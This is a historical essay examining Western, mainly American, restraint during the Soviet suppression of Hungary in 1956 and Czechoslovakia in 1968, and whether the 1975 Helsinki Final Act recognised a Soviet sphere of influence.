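About 96 per cent of roughly a thousand Hungarian refugees interviewed in Austria said that Hungarians had counted on help from the West. According to Békés, 77 per cent of these thought the help would be military. He concludes that years of American liberation propaganda persuaded many of the young workers who took up arms, and he assigns the United States some indirect responsibility for how violent the uprising became.

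The same survey only partly supports this. Asked why Hungarians had risen, 40 per cent of respondents named the Polish example as the most important reason and 11 per cent named Western encouragement. Of those who had expected aid, 19 per cent attributed their expectation to foreign broadcasts in general, 10 per cent to Western propaganda and 7 per cent to Radio Free Europe. Landa puts more of the blame on radio reports of United Nations debates, and especially on the news that the UN was sending an emergency force to Egypt, which some Hungarians took to mean that troops were coming to them too. However, only 5 per cent gave confidence in the UN as their reason. Landa answers that people who had just seen the UN fail would be unlikely to mention it, which is plausible but cannot be checked. All the figures come from people who had fled, so they may not hold for those who stayed.

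### Three explanations for Western restraint

Békés attributes Western passivity to the division of Europe that had existed since 1945. He considers Suez only "a handy excuse" and points out that the West was just as passive over Czechoslovakia in 1968, when it had no such distraction. A State Department paper that Dulles approved on 29 October supports his view. It recommended reassuring Moscow that the United States would "recognize legitimate Soviet security interests" in its relations with the satellites.

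This shows that American officials accepted the sphere as a fact, but not that they had made a bargain about it. The same paper kept full independence for the satellites as the eventual goal. There is no sign that either side made its restraint conditional on the other's, as a bargain would require. In Landa's account of the discussions in Washington, nobody argued that helping the Hungarians would free Moscow to help rebels in the American sphere. Dulles gave his assurance without asking for anything in return. Khrushchev told the Presidium that the West would exploit a Soviet retreat, so he does not seem to have relied on Western restraint.

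Fear of war appears in the records far more often. On 5 November Donald Quarles, the secretary of the Air Force, told colleagues, "We cannot help unless we are willing to risk a full scale atomic war." Eisenhower seems to have worried more than his advisers did. The intelligence agencies reported on 30 October that American action short of open military intervention, or obvious preparation for it, was unlikely to make Moscow deliberately accept a greater risk of general war, though they added that both sides might still stumble into one. Fear of war is enough to explain why the United States sent no troops to Hungary, but it explains less convincingly why it left a diplomatic proposal until too late.

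Eisenhower later also gave a practical reason for not intervening, which was that an army could not easily have reached Hungary because it bordered only Communist countries and neutral Austria. The Americans had no plan for such an uprising, and their main allies opposed a more active policy. Small arms would have been easier to send, since there was a stock of suitable weapons in West Germany and the Austrian border was porous. But it is doubtful that enough of them could have reached Budapest in twelve days to make any difference against Soviet armoured divisions.

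The three explanations leave out another motive. For several days American officials believed that staying out was working. On 31 October Dulles told Nixon that they were seeing "the beginning of the collapse of the Soviet Empire", and the Joint Chiefs thought that Soviet troops might leave Hungary without American involvement. Officials saw no point in helping the uprising when they expected it to fail, and thought it needed no help when it seemed to have succeeded. On this evidence, fear of war limited how far Washington would go, and misjudgement and delay explain much of why it did not do more within that limit.

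### Whether the reassurance affected the Soviet decision

The notes of the Presidium's meeting on the morning of 31 October do not support some scholars' claim that Bohlen's message gave the Kremlin a green light. The timing is suspicious, because Bohlen spoke to Molotov and Zhukov on the evening of 30 October and the Presidium reversed its decision at that meeting. But the notes contain no mention of his approach, statements by Western leaders or the Security Council debate, and Khrushchev's argument was about prestige.

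Dulles had already given this assurance publicly on 27 October, and three days later the Presidium voted to withdraw. That vote would be hard to explain if his assurance had encouraged an invasion. Moscow may not have believed him. On 28 October the head of the KGB reported from Budapest, citing two American diplomatic couriers, that UN troops would soon move in and "a second Korea" would follow.

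This omission from the notes is not conclusive, however, because they are fragmentary and Russia still keeps its diplomatic cables from these years closed. On the day of the Dallas speech, a NATO official, Alberico Casardi, advised member governments to keep Moscow guessing, because if they ruled out intervention the Stalinists could claim "carte blanche to take any repressive measures they want". Dulles's speech went against this advice, though six days earlier he had already said on television that the United States would not send troops. The assurance may have made the invasion look safer to Soviet generals without being raised in the debate over whether to invade.

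How much the American message could have mattered also depends on how open the Soviet leaders were to a different outcome. The historian Mark Kramer takes their decision of 30 October as a sign that one was possible. Békés reads it as an offer to withdraw Soviet troops only if Nagy restored order, kept the Communist system and stayed in the Soviet bloc. After a week of fighting, no Hungarian leader could have met these conditions. Even Mikoyan, who pleaded for more time on 1 November, said that Moscow could not let Hungary leave its camp. If Békés is right, the American message had little to do with the result, since the Soviet leaders would have invaded without it.

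### The dead, the prisoners and the refugees

Landa cites one count of 2,000 Hungarians killed, 17,000 wounded, 13,000 imprisoned or deported, and 229 sentenced and executed. He also mentions a source that gives 26,000 imprisoned and as many as 600 executed. More than 700 Soviet soldiers died. Nearly 200,000 people fled, out of a population of just under ten million. The Wilson Center essay matches the refugee figure but gives only "hundreds" of prisoners, which is far too low compared with the other figures.

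Nagy took refuge in the Yugoslav embassy. The new regime lured him out and executed him in June 1958. The American legation sheltered Cardinal József Mindszenty, the head of the Hungarian Catholic Church, who arrived on the morning of the invasion and was still living there in the 1960s. The legation turned away Béla Kovács, a minister in Nagy's government who had already spent years in Soviet captivity.

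### An amnesty in exchange for silence

Western governments had failed to stop the invasion, but they could still embarrass the resulting regime. The United Nations postponed its decision on whether Kádár's delegates could represent Hungary, and in January 1957 it set up a committee to investigate. As Borhi shows in *Dealing with Dictatorship* (2013), these measures left Kádár's government an international outcast. The Americans stopped short of having its delegates rejected altogether, partly because doing so might set a precedent for excluding Taiwan.

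For years the pressure achieved little. The Hungarian foreign minister announced at the UN in 1958 that the trials were over, and Lodge immediately replied that courts had just convicted four more leaders of the uprising. Hungary declared a partial amnesty in 1960. In August 1961 an American official told the Hungarian chargé d'affaires in Washington that the United States hoped for a general amnesty and would then drop the "Hungarian question", as diplomats called the UN dispute. The Hungarians rejected this as interference in their internal affairs.

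Much of the negotiation that followed was about wording. American officials insisted that an amnesty was a suggestion, not a condition. In the autumn of 1962 they handed over a paper that avoided the word "amnesty" and that they took care not to call a diplomatic note. In it they expressed the hope that Hungary would, on its own initiative, publicly release anyone still in prison for taking part in the events of 1956. In return the United States would see that the UN ended its investigation, passed no more resolutions criticising Hungary, and accepted the Hungarian delegates.

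Moscow was more willing to settle than Budapest. The Soviet ambassador raised no objection, and Khrushchev told Kádár that there was nothing wrong with accepting the American terms. Kádár's party then announced that 95 per cent of those convicted over the 1956 uprising were already free. The government declared an amnesty in April 1963, and in May the UN accepted Hungary's delegates.

Borhi calls this the first American diplomatic success behind the Iron Curtain, and reports that the Hungarian foreign minister acknowledged that American pressure had ended the reprisals. But Kádár also wanted Western trade to modernise the economy, and his regime felt secure enough to release prisoners. American leverage was declining, because Asian and African governments regarded the issue as a Cold War quarrel and Britain was eager to be rid of it. The bargain came too late for those already executed. Still,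 Washington seems to have hastened the prisoners' release by holding out for them against the advice of its own diplomats in Budapest.

In return, the United States gave up its main public platform for protesting against what had happened in Hungary. Unlike the restraint of 1956, this was an explicit exchange, with written terms and obligations on each side. It came as American aims in the region were shrinking. By 1964 government planners were warning that "unbridled nationalism" might follow if Eastern Europe regained its independence, and they proposed "loosening (but not severing)" its ties to Moscow.

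## The West and the invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968

Four years after American planners proposed loosening Eastern Europe's ties to Moscow, Czechoslovakia seemed to be loosening its own. In January 1968 Alexander Dubček replaced Antonín Novotný, a loyal follower of Moscow, as head of the country's Communist Party. The new leaders freed the press, radio and television, and in April they adopted an Action Program of political and economic reforms. They spoke of "socialism with a human face", and this period became known as the Prague Spring. Unlike Imre Nagy in 1956, Dubček did not try to leave the Warsaw Pact. *Was 1968 a Strategic Watershed of the Cold War?* (Mastny, 2005) shows that he even backed Moscow in its quarrel with Romania, the alliance's most disobedient member. But the Polish and East German leaders feared that the reforms would spread, and on 8 April the Soviet defence minister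 issued the first secret orders to prepare an invasion.

### American silence before the invasion

On 24 April Clark Clifford, the American defence secretary, asked the National Security Council whether the Soviet Union might use force in Eastern Europe, and suggested some contingency planning. Charles Bohlen, who had been ambassador in Moscow in 1956, replied that the Soviet leaders would be reluctant to repeat what they had done in Hungary, according to notes by Davis (1968), a member of the council's staff.

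In early May, Soviet troops in Poland held manoeuvres near the Czechoslovak border. Eugene Rostow, the State Department's under secretary for political affairs, wanted to send Moscow a private warning while it was still hesitating. In *Memorandum From the Under Secretary of State for Political Affairs (Rostow)* (1968), he told Secretary of State Dean Rusk that American passivity during the Communist takeover in Prague in 1948 had been one of the worst mistakes since the war. He also thought that Eisenhower's promise not to intervene in 1956 had given the Soviets "a full license", but the surviving notes of the Soviet leaders' meetings do not support this claim.

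Rostow proposed that President Lyndon Johnson and Rusk see the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, and tell him that the United States had no intention of interfering in Czechoslovakia's internal affairs and hoped the Soviet Union would not either. They would add that force in Europe might set off events that neither side could control. This offer of mutual non-interference differed greatly from a spheres-of-influence bargain because it would have required Moscow to stay out of a country in its own sphere.

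Rusk's deputy, Nicholas Katzenbach, wrote that he disagreed "strongly with both the analysis and the recommendations", and Rusk added, "So do I." Bischof's *No Action* (2008) instead gives Rusk's reply as "no action", words that Bischof takes to sum up the whole American response to the crisis. In both versions, Rusk rejected the proposal.

For the rest of the summer, Washington avoided public sympathy with the reformers. On 22 July, after Moscow claimed to have found American-made weapons for "counterrevolutionaries" in a Czechoslovak drainage pipe, Rusk summoned Dobrynin and protested, but also said that the United States had not sought to involve itself. The Foreign Service Journal (2008) described Rusk as reluctant to hold even this one meeting and called Washington's restraint exaggerated. On 10 August Richard Nixon, the Republican candidate for president, suggested to Johnson and Rusk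 that the best public line was to express sympathy and explain that saying more would not help. Rusk agreed, saying, "Don't give the Russians a pretext for action."

Jacob Beam, who in 1956 had advised the Pentagon against answering the military attaché in Budapest, was now ambassador in Prague. He later explained that the Czechs themselves had discouraged Western intervention, and that Western governments thought restraint was the policy least likely to provoke a Soviet attack. They therefore made no plans in case one occurred. Mastny thinks their basic mistake was to assume that the Soviet decision depended on what the West did. Fojtek (2003) notes in *West European Security in the Aftermath of the 1968 Soviet Invasion* that other historians, including Jiří Valenta, argue that American policy encouraged the invasion.

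The discussions in Moscow partly support each side. On 19 July Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, still preferred a political solution because he feared that an invasion might provoke a military conflict with the West. His foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, assured the Politburo that "there is no danger of a large-scale war now" and argued that if Czechoslovakia left the Soviet bloc, other countries might be tempted to follow. The motive for invading therefore came from inside the bloc, but Western restraint made it easier for Gromyko to answer Brezhnev's main objection. A private Western warning in May or June would have reached leaders who had not yet made up their minds, but it is much less certain that it would have changed the outcome.

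### Hopes over Vietnam

The Vietnam War gave Johnson reasons for restraint over Czechoslovakia. On 31 March he had announced that he would not run for re-election, and he wanted to end the war before he left office. In June the Soviet premier, Aleksei Kosygin, wrote to him that a complete halt to the bombing of North Vietnam could lead to a breakthrough in the peace talks. Clifford thought the letter promising, and the chief American negotiator, Averell Harriman, believed that only a dialogue with Kosygin would end the war. Fojtek (2008), in *U.S. Foreign Policy Towards Czechoslovakia in 1968*, concludes that these hopes practically ruled out any American response to the invasion beyond words.

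Czechoslovakia was also one of North Vietnam's largest arms suppliers, and its reformers opposed the American war as firmly as their predecessors had. In late July Nixon asked whether the Czechoslovak situation could be "put on the scales" with Vietnam. Rusk answered that there was little room for dealing with the Soviets, even if they invaded. So American leaders considered a trade, but there is no sign that they proposed one to Moscow.

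### Dobrynin's visit to the White House

At the end of July the Soviet and Czechoslovak leaders met at the border station of Čierna nad Tisou, and on 3 August the Warsaw Pact leaders, except Romania's, signed a joint declaration in Bratislava. The American embassy thought Dubček had withstood the Soviet threat of force. But its *Telegram From the Embassy in Czechoslovakia to the Department of State* (1968) lists among his concessions a common obligation to defend socialist achievements, which the embassy thought Moscow might later use to justify intervention.

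Three days after Bratislava, the Soviet leaders decided to invade unless Prague changed course at the last moment. Five Warsaw Pact governments gave final approval on 18 August. The next evening, at a dinner on the boat *Honey Fitz*, Eugene Rostow told Dobrynin that the Americans had tried not to complicate the problem for Moscow, and Dobrynin replied that his government appreciated this. The exchange shows that both sides had noticed American restraint, though neither man mentioned anything owed in return.

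Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, came to the White House at a quarter past eight on the evening of 20 August. Johnson expected to settle a joint announcement, planned for the next morning, of his visit to the Soviet Union, where he hoped to discuss limits on strategic weapons. Instead, Dobrynin read out a message from his government about the invasion. The Soviet government claimed that the Czechoslovak government had asked for troops against a conspiracy of "external and internal forces", and that the operation did not touch American state interests and should not harm relations between the two powers.

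Johnson thanked Dobrynin, said he would reply after talking to Rusk in the morning, and returned to the wording of the summit announcement. They then discussed the Texas flag. Dobrynin wrote in his memoirs that the most remarkable thing about the evening was Johnson's continuing hope for a summit. Within hours Johnson told Nixon by telephone that he had not understood everything the ambassador said, according to the transcript in History News Network's *LBJ, Nixon, & Czechoslovakia*. This excuse explains only part of his reaction, since his adviser Walt Rostow had summarised the message for him while Dobrynin was still in the room.

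The National Security Council met two hours later. Johnson called the invasion aggression and worried that going to Moscow would look like condoning it. Rusk said the Soviets held the United States "in contempt", but warned that if Washington supported the Czechs at the United Nations, Moscow could retaliate against West Berlin. General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, saw no possible military action: "We do not have the forces to do it." Vice President Hubert Humphrey said the United States could only "snort and talk".

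Rusk summoned Dobrynin at about half past eleven. He said that Washington could not understand the Soviet claim that Czechoslovakia had asked for the intervention, because Radio Prague was reporting that the troops had entered without the knowledge of the president, the prime minister or Dubček. The Americans also cancelled the next morning's announcement of the summit.

### Back to détente within four weeks

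The UN Security Council voted thirteen to two to take up the invasion, with the Soviet Union and Hungary against. The Soviet Union then vetoed a resolution of condemnation. Rusk expected 80 or 90 votes in the General Assembly, but the question never reached it. Soviet forces had taken Dubček and several colleagues to Moscow, where on 26 August they signed a protocol whose terms included having the matter removed from the Council's agenda. The official communiqué promised to withdraw the troops gradually as the situation "normalises". *Kremlin Gives New Warning To Czechs*, a press report of the time held by Papers Past, noted that it set no date.

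NATO cancelled reductions in its conventional forces. Clifford had already told the cabinet that the invasion might help the government resist a cut in American troops in Europe. In November Rusk asked the allies for a specific warning against Soviet moves on Yugoslavia, Austria or Finland, but they did not agree and issued a mild communiqué.

Washington was firmer over Romania, although Romania also belonged to the Warsaw Pact. At the end of August American intelligence thought it had seen threatening Soviet troop movements near the Romanian border. Rusk warned Dobrynin against any action there or in West Berlin, and Johnson followed with a public warning. Notes of an American discussion in early September, released by the CIA (1968), record that Dobrynin gave a verbal assurance about both places. Mastny found no evidence that Moscow had planned to invade Romania, so the warning may not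 have prevented anything. But it shows that the Americans were willing to warn Moscow about a country in the Soviet sphere, as Eugene Rostow had wanted to do over Czechoslovakia in May. Mastny attributes the difference mainly to politics, since Romania's leaders had courted American favour while the Czechoslovak reformers had kept their distance.

The early September notes describe relations with Moscow as "deeply affected", but add that the invasion did not necessarily block talks on missile defence. In mid-September Dobrynin asked whether the United States would demand an announcement of troop withdrawals from Czechoslovakia before such talks began. Walt Rostow told him there were no conditions. On 16 September, less than four weeks after the invasion, Pentagon officials discussed a plan under which Johnson would write to Kosygin to revive the summit if the Czechs would "stay quiet for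 a week". The plan set no conditions for the occupying army. Clifford's deputy, Paul Nitze, protested that it would wreck NATO.

The prospect of early missile talks also alarmed West German leaders. The summit never took place, because Nixon won the November election and, according to a State Department history, let Moscow know he had his own plans for negotiating. Strategic arms talks opened late in 1969. Soviet diplomats helped arrange the enlarged peace talks on Vietnam in January 1969, but the war went on for years.

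### The alleged assurance about Yalta

While Dubček and his colleagues were in Moscow, they heard a much worse account of American conduct. The story is usually traced to Mlynar (1980), *Nightfrost in Prague*, a memoir by Zdeněk Mlynář, a party secretary who joined the talks there and went into exile in the 1970s. In the version that circulates, Brezhnev said he had asked Johnson whether the United States still recognised the results of the 1945 Yalta and Potsdam conferences. On 18 August he was supposedly told that it did so without reservation for Czechoslovakia and Romania, but that Yugoslavia would need discussion.

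The published American documents from that summer contain neither the question nor the answer, and they make the exchange unlikely. Rusk and Clifford both told the emergency meeting that the invasion surprised them. Less than two weeks after supposedly conceding Romania, Washington warned Moscow to leave it alone. The alleged answer would also have come too late to explain the invasion, which Soviet leaders had agreed to in principle on 6 August. In *Nové zdroje o sovietskom rozhodovacom procese v priebehu československej krízy 1968*, Williams (1998) uses newly opened archives to argue that a fairly united Politburo invaded because it believed Dubček was deceiving it. This explanation does not require American consent.

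The story is stranger still because the Allies promised free elections in liberated Europe in the Yalta agreements. Recognising Yalta could mean accepting Soviet domination only if "Yalta" was shorthand for the division that followed.

Brezhnev's claim may have had some basis, however. In the Soviet record of his meeting with Dobrynin on 22 July, Rusk calls events in Prague a matter for the Czechs first and then for "the Czechs and the other nations of the Warsaw Pact". The American record lacks that phrase, and in it Rusk cites Thomas Jefferson on the right of peoples to order their own affairs. Mastny suspects that either side may have trimmed its version. If the Soviet one is accurate, Rusk came close to conceding Moscow a say in Czechoslovakia's affairs. On 20 August Johnson assured Dobrynin that he could rely on what Rusk had told him, but by then the invasion was already under way.

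The American record is also incomplete, because the editors of the published documents could not find the memoranda on the other subjects that Eugene Rostow and Dobrynin discussed on 19 August. They therefore cannot rule out every private remark. Brezhnev most likely invented the assurance or greatly embellished it to convince frightened men that nobody would help them. He was right that nobody would, and he could have learned this from American conduct alone. Bischof records that much of the Western press and some French officials also suspected that Washington had given Moscow a green light.

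### The Brezhnev Doctrine and the Dominican Republic

On 25 September the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* published a justification of the invasion. According to the article, each socialist country could choose its own path only so long as its choices did not damage socialism at home or the interests of the other socialist countries. If they did, the others had a duty to act, and sovereignty in the ordinary legal sense did not protect the offender. Western commentators called this the Brezhnev Doctrine, and Brezhnev repeated the argument at a Polish party congress in November. Rusk, quoted by Fojtek, called the article a "naked doctrinal pretext" for intervention. Mastny thinks its novelty is overrated, because Moscow was only putting into words what it had already done, and the Bratislava declaration of 3 August had included the same idea in milder language.

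The United States had used a similar argument three years earlier. In April 1965 rebels in the Dominican Republic tried to restore Juan Bosch, an elected president whom the army had overthrown. Johnson sent in marines, at first to protect American citizens, and the force soon grew to more than 20,000. On 2 May he declared that the American nations would not permit another Communist government in the Western Hemisphere. The Organization of American States then gave the intervention collective authority by creating an inter-American force. The Soviet Union condemned the landings in the Security Council, where its resolution against them failed, but it sent the rebels no arms. A conservative, Joaquín Balaguer, won the election of 1966, and the American troops left that September.

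Thomas Franck and Edward Weisband argued in *Word Politics* (1971) that the justifications for these interventions mattered as much as the troops. When a superpower defends an intervention, it announces a principle that its rival can claim in its own region. Johnson had said that a regional community could keep an alien ideology out of a member state, regardless of that state's sovereignty. In 1968 the Soviet government made much the same argument for keeping capitalism out of the socialist community. In Franck and Weisband's view, Washington had in effect licensed the invasion of Czechoslovakia before it took place, and the Brezhnev Doctrine would license the next American intervention.

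The evidence that the American intervention in the Dominican Republic in 1965 led to the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia is weak. Soviet troops had crushed the Hungarian uprising nine years before Johnson's speech defending the intervention, and nobody in the Politburo discussions that Mastny describes appealed to the Dominican precedent. The intervention more plausibly weakened American protest, since Washington had overridden a neighbour's sovereignty itself and could not denounce the Soviet argument in 1968 without embarrassment. Each superpower condemned the other's intervention loudly at the UN but gave no material help to those resisting it. This fits the tacit understanding that Paul Keal inferred from the two cases. But Moscow had little means of supporting rebels in the Caribbean against an American army, so its restraint may have had nothing to do with reciprocity.

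### What the invasion changed between East and West

Mastny argues that the invasion changed how both alliances thought about war in Europe, and rejects the view, expressed in a quip often attributed to Johnson, that it was merely an accident on the road to détente. The Soviet army achieved surprise with about half a million men, but then its food trains ran late, its helicopters landed in the wrong places, its columns failed to secure fuel depots, and local people moved the road signs. Against armed resistance, much of the force would soon have run out of fuel, although under Soviet war plans it was supposed to reach the Rhine within a week. Moscow also lost the use of the Czechoslovak army, which had been an important part of its western front and never recovered.

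Viktor Suvorov, a former Soviet officer, later wrote that his unit had orders to stop and hold fire if it met NATO troops, and to let diplomats draw a border between eastern and western Czechoslovakia. If this is true, the Soviet leaders were less willing to fight than Western governments assumed. Mastny could neither confirm nor refute Suvorov's account because the relevant Russian military archives remain closed.

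Fojtek disagrees about the immediate effect, arguing that the invasion shifted the balance of power in Central Europe towards Moscow by putting several hundred thousand Warsaw Pact troops in Czechoslovakia. Mastny's evidence about the army's performance is a good reason to give those numbers less weight. Mastny's larger conclusion, that neither side deliberately risked disaster in Europe after 1968, is harder to prove, since both had already been cautious during the crisis.

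### Two decades of restored rule

The people of Czechoslovakia bore the consequences of this calmer relationship between the alliances. Dubček and his colleagues ordered the army not to resist, so the fighting in Budapest was not repeated. Czech historians usually say that 137 Czechoslovaks died in the occupation by the end of 1968, though an earlier count was 108. About 70,000 people left the country in the first wave of emigration, and estimates of the total up to 1989 are as high as 300,000. Taking in these emigrants was the only substantial support that Western countries gave.

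In April 1969 Gustáv Husák replaced Dubček as party leader and began what the regime called normalisation. The party expelled more than 300,000 members and, including those who left, lost nearly half a million, close to a third of its membership. Many of them lost their jobs, and the authorities often kept their children out of university. Dubček ended up working for the forestry service in Slovakia. Unlike in Hungary, the regime did not execute the reform leaders, but it also offered no general thaw like the one Kádár had allowed after 1963. Opposition shrank to small circles, from which the dissidents of Charter 77 emerged.

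Husák remained leader until the end of 1987, and Communist rule lasted until late 1989. That December, the five governments that had invaded jointly declared that they had interfered in the internal affairs of a sovereign state.

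## The Helsinki Final Act of 1975

Seven years after Soviet tanks entered Prague, the Soviet Union promised in writing not to intervene in the affairs of any other European state. The promise is part of the Final Act of the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe, which the leaders of 35 states signed in Helsinki on 1 August 1975. The United States and Canada took part, and Albania was the only European country to refuse. The signatories also promised to respect human rights, and for the next fifteen years East and West argued over whether one promise limited the other.

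### What Moscow wanted

*The Helsinki Process* (Fry, 1993) traces the Soviet idea of a conference to February 1954, when Vyacheslav Molotov proposed a 50-year security treaty among European states, with the United States only as an observer. Western governments saw this as an attempt to replace NATO and rejected it. Leonid Brezhnev revived the idea in 1966, and in March 1969, seven months after the invasion of Czechoslovakia, the Warsaw Pact formally proposed a conference. This time Moscow assured Washington that it would be invited.

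According to Fry, Soviet leaders hoped to gain influence in Western Europe and to win legitimacy for the frontiers and regimes that the war had left in the East. Eastern Europe also wanted Western goods and technology that the Soviet economy could not supply, and the American diplomat Warren Zimmermann thought Brezhnev had the less obvious aim of finding a framework that would both allow and contain these contacts with the West.

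Hentsch (1977), in *Le non-lieu d'Helsinki*, a critique of Western strategy at the conference, observed that Moscow could already hold Eastern Europe without a signed agreement. Western passivity in 1956 had shown that nobody would contest its control by force. But Soviet leaders had always cared about the legal form of their relations with capitalist states and wanted those states to accept the post-war order in law as well as in fact.

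NATO replied in December 1969 that it first wanted progress on Berlin and between the two German states. It also suggested that East and West could achieve more through "freer movement of people, ideas and information". Agreements on Berlin and Germany followed, and preparatory talks opened in Helsinki in November 1972. *Preparing for Helsinki* (2020), an essay on the British government's history blog, argues that without Western tactics in those talks the Final Act would have had no human rights content. The West Europeans did most of this negotiating. Henry Kissinger, who directed American foreign policy under Presidents Nixon and Ford, cared more about arms control and, according to Fry, was prepared to compromise at the conference in return for Soviet concessions elsewhere.

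Anatoly Dobrynin recalled in his memoirs that the human rights language worried several members of the Politburo, and that Andrei Gromyko reassured them: "We are masters in our own house." The Soviet leaders also had a precedent. The Atlantic Council's *Fifty years later, the Helsinki process stands as a turning point* (2023), an essay by the former American diplomat Daniel Fried, points out that Stalin had signed a declaration on liberated Europe at Yalta and suffered little for ignoring it.

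### The principles and the provisions on human contacts

The negotiators sorted their proposals into three "baskets", covering security, economic cooperation, and humanitarian matters. The security basket opens with ten principles, which the signatories promised to apply to one another "irrespective of their political, economic or social systems". The Act is not a treaty, so a state that broke it faced complaints and embarrassment but no legal penalty. The Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe's *Final Act* (1975) does not mention spheres of influence.

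In Principle I, on sovereign equality, the signatories accepted one another's right to choose their own political and economic systems, to join alliances or stay out of them, and to be neutral, a right Imre Nagy had claimed for Hungary in 1956. They also agreed that states could lawfully change their frontiers "by peaceful means and by agreement". West Germany insisted on this sentence to keep reunification possible.

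In Principle III the participating states "regard as inviolable all one another's frontiers" and promise not to assault them or demand any part of another state's territory. Nobody may move an inviolable frontier by force, but it need not be permanent. Sadigbayli (2022), in *Codification of the inviolability of frontiers principle in the Helsinki Final Act*, reads the provisions together as a ban on force and on any change without consent. Moscow preferred a stronger meaning, and the Russian version uses a word closer to "unbreakable". But the two German states united by agreement in 1990, as Principle I allowed.

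Principle VI, the non-interference clause, requires states to refrain from "any intervention, direct or indirect, individual or collective" in matters within another state's domestic jurisdiction, "regardless of their mutual relations". That last phrase excluded the Brezhnev Doctrine, under which socialist states had special duties to one another. The principle also prohibits armed intervention, coercion, and help for activities aimed at "the violent overthrow of the regime", so it would have ruled out sending rifles to Budapest. It does not ban broadcasts, public criticism or asylum, although a government could try to stretch "indirect" to cover them.

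Under Principle VII, states undertook to respect human rights, "including the freedom of thought, conscience, religion or belief", and to promote them "jointly and separately". They also confirmed the individual's right to "know and act upon his rights and duties" in this field, and promised to honour the human rights agreements that already bound them, such as the United Nations covenants. A closing paragraph requires states to apply all ten principles equally, "each of them being interpreted taking into account the others". On paper, then, a government could not use non-intervention to cancel its human rights promises, or human rights to excuse an invasion.

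The third basket deals with people's everyday contacts between East and West. The signatories made it "their aim to facilitate freer movement and contacts". They would treat requests to join relatives abroad "in a positive and humanitarian spirit", reconsider refusals at reasonably short intervals, and look favourably on exit permits for people marrying foreigners. Foreign journalists were to have more freedom to travel and send out their material, and would not be expelled for legitimate work. Most of these are statements of intention, often qualified by words like "gradually" and "where necessary".

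The basket's preamble also calls for "full respect for the principles guiding relations among participating States". Hentsch called a similar reference in the conference's agenda a safety valve, because it let Eastern delegates invoke non-intervention whenever they liked. He found that Eastern delegates tabled only thirteen proposals on the third basket in the first months of the Geneva negotiations. They mostly waited while Western delegations reworked their own drafts until the drafts contained much less.

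### Whether the West recognised the Soviet sphere

Short accounts of the Act usually present it as a trade. CVCE's *The Helsinki Summit* says that the participants "recognised the de facto borders" of post-war Europe and that the human rights clause gave Moscow more difficulty. The Center for History and New Media's *Helsinki Accords* says that the Warsaw Pact countries celebrated the acknowledgment of their boundaries, and the West European democracies the East's acceptance of the ten principles. Critics at the time went further, claiming that the West had recognised the Soviet sphere itself.

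The two sides traded some concessions in the negotiations. Fry reports that the Soviet delegation gave way on human contacts soon after the Western states accepted the inviolability of frontiers. But the West had little left to concede on frontiers, because West Germany had already promised Moscow in 1970 to regard all frontiers in Europe as inviolable and had given up its claims to land that was now Polish. Accepting a frontier is also different from accepting one power's authority over the country behind it, and the Act gave Moscow no right in Hungary that it did not have in Portugal.

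The British writer Richard Davy argues that the Act did not recognise any sphere of influence. He disagrees with American historians who say that it endorsed the division of Europe and that its later effects were accidental. He argues that the nine members of the European Community, with help from neutral countries, resisted pressure from both Moscow and Washington to confirm the status quo, and deliberately made the Act an agenda for change. Soviet diplomats tried hard to include "peaceful coexistence", their doctrine for relations between capitalist and socialist states. Western negotiators kept it out because they wanted the same principles to govern relations among all the signatories, including those between Moscow and its allies. Even Sir Terence Garvey, the British ambassador in Moscow and one of the conference's most sceptical observers, conceded in September 1975 that the Act was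 "greatly different" from early Soviet proposals. Soviet newspapers nevertheless described its ten principles as the quintessence of peaceful coexistence.

Davy is right about the text, but Western conduct is harder to defend. Fried sees "a tacit acceptance of Soviet domination over Eastern Europe" in Nixon and Kissinger's détente policy, and quotes Nixon's assurance to Congress in 1970 that the United States did not intend to undermine "the legitimate security interests of the Soviet Union" in Eastern Europe. John Foster Dulles had approved much the same phrase in October 1956. Western governments could refuse to recognise the sphere in Helsinki and still respect it in practice. The common summary attributes to the Act a concession that the West had made informally long before.

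### The charge of betrayal

The novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn, whom the Soviet government had expelled in 1974, made the best-known attack on non-interference a month before the signing. "On our crowded planet there are no longer any internal affairs," he told a Washington banquet of the AFL-CIO, the American trade union federation, in *Words of Warning to the Western World* (Solzhenitsyn, 1975). He said the Communist leaders wanted to be left alone to "strangle our citizens in peace and quiet", and urged his listeners to "interfere more and more". *Solzhenitsyn We Beg You to Interfere* (Human Rights for Workers, 2008), a blog post by someone who attended as a junior State Department official, reports that senior officials stayed away, though it wrongly places the speech in the Carter years.

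Émigrés from Eastern Europe objected most to the fate of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which the Soviet Union had annexed in 1940. The *Wall Street Journal* ran an editorial headlined "Jerry, Don't Go". President Ford replied that he would rather read that than headlines all over Europe about the United States boycotting hopes of peace. He also said that Washington had "never recognized the Soviet incorporation" of the Baltic states, and signing the Act did not change this.

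Hentsch, who had little sympathy for Western aims, also thought the West had made a fool's bargain, a *marché de dupes*. In his view, Western governments had tried to trade legitimacy for the opening of Eastern societies and got only diluted promises. He was judging the text only a year after the signing, and warned that even several years later it would be hard to prove that the Act had increased contacts.

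### The Sonnenfeldt affair

Four months after Helsinki, remarks at a private meeting seemed to prove the critics right. On 14 December 1975 Helmut Sonnenfeldt, Kissinger's adviser on Soviet affairs, spoke in London to the American ambassadors in Europe. According to the U.S. State Department's *Notes of a Meeting of European Chiefs of Mission Conference* (1975), he called Eastern Europe an area "within their [the Soviets'] scope and area of natural interest". He regretted that Moscow held the region by military force alone. He warned that this "inorganic, unnatural relationship" might one day explode and start a third world war, and said American policy should help to make it "an organic one".

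Sonnenfeldt also recommended the "Finlandization" of Eastern Europe. Finland was a democracy that took care not to offend Moscow in its foreign policy. The ambassador to Finland, Mark Austad, disliked the word, and Sonnenfeldt answered that he used it only "in the security of this room". Another ambassador said he would be glad to see Finnish conditions elsewhere in thirty or forty years. The later uproar obscured the fact that such conditions would have meant free elections for most East Europeans in 1975.

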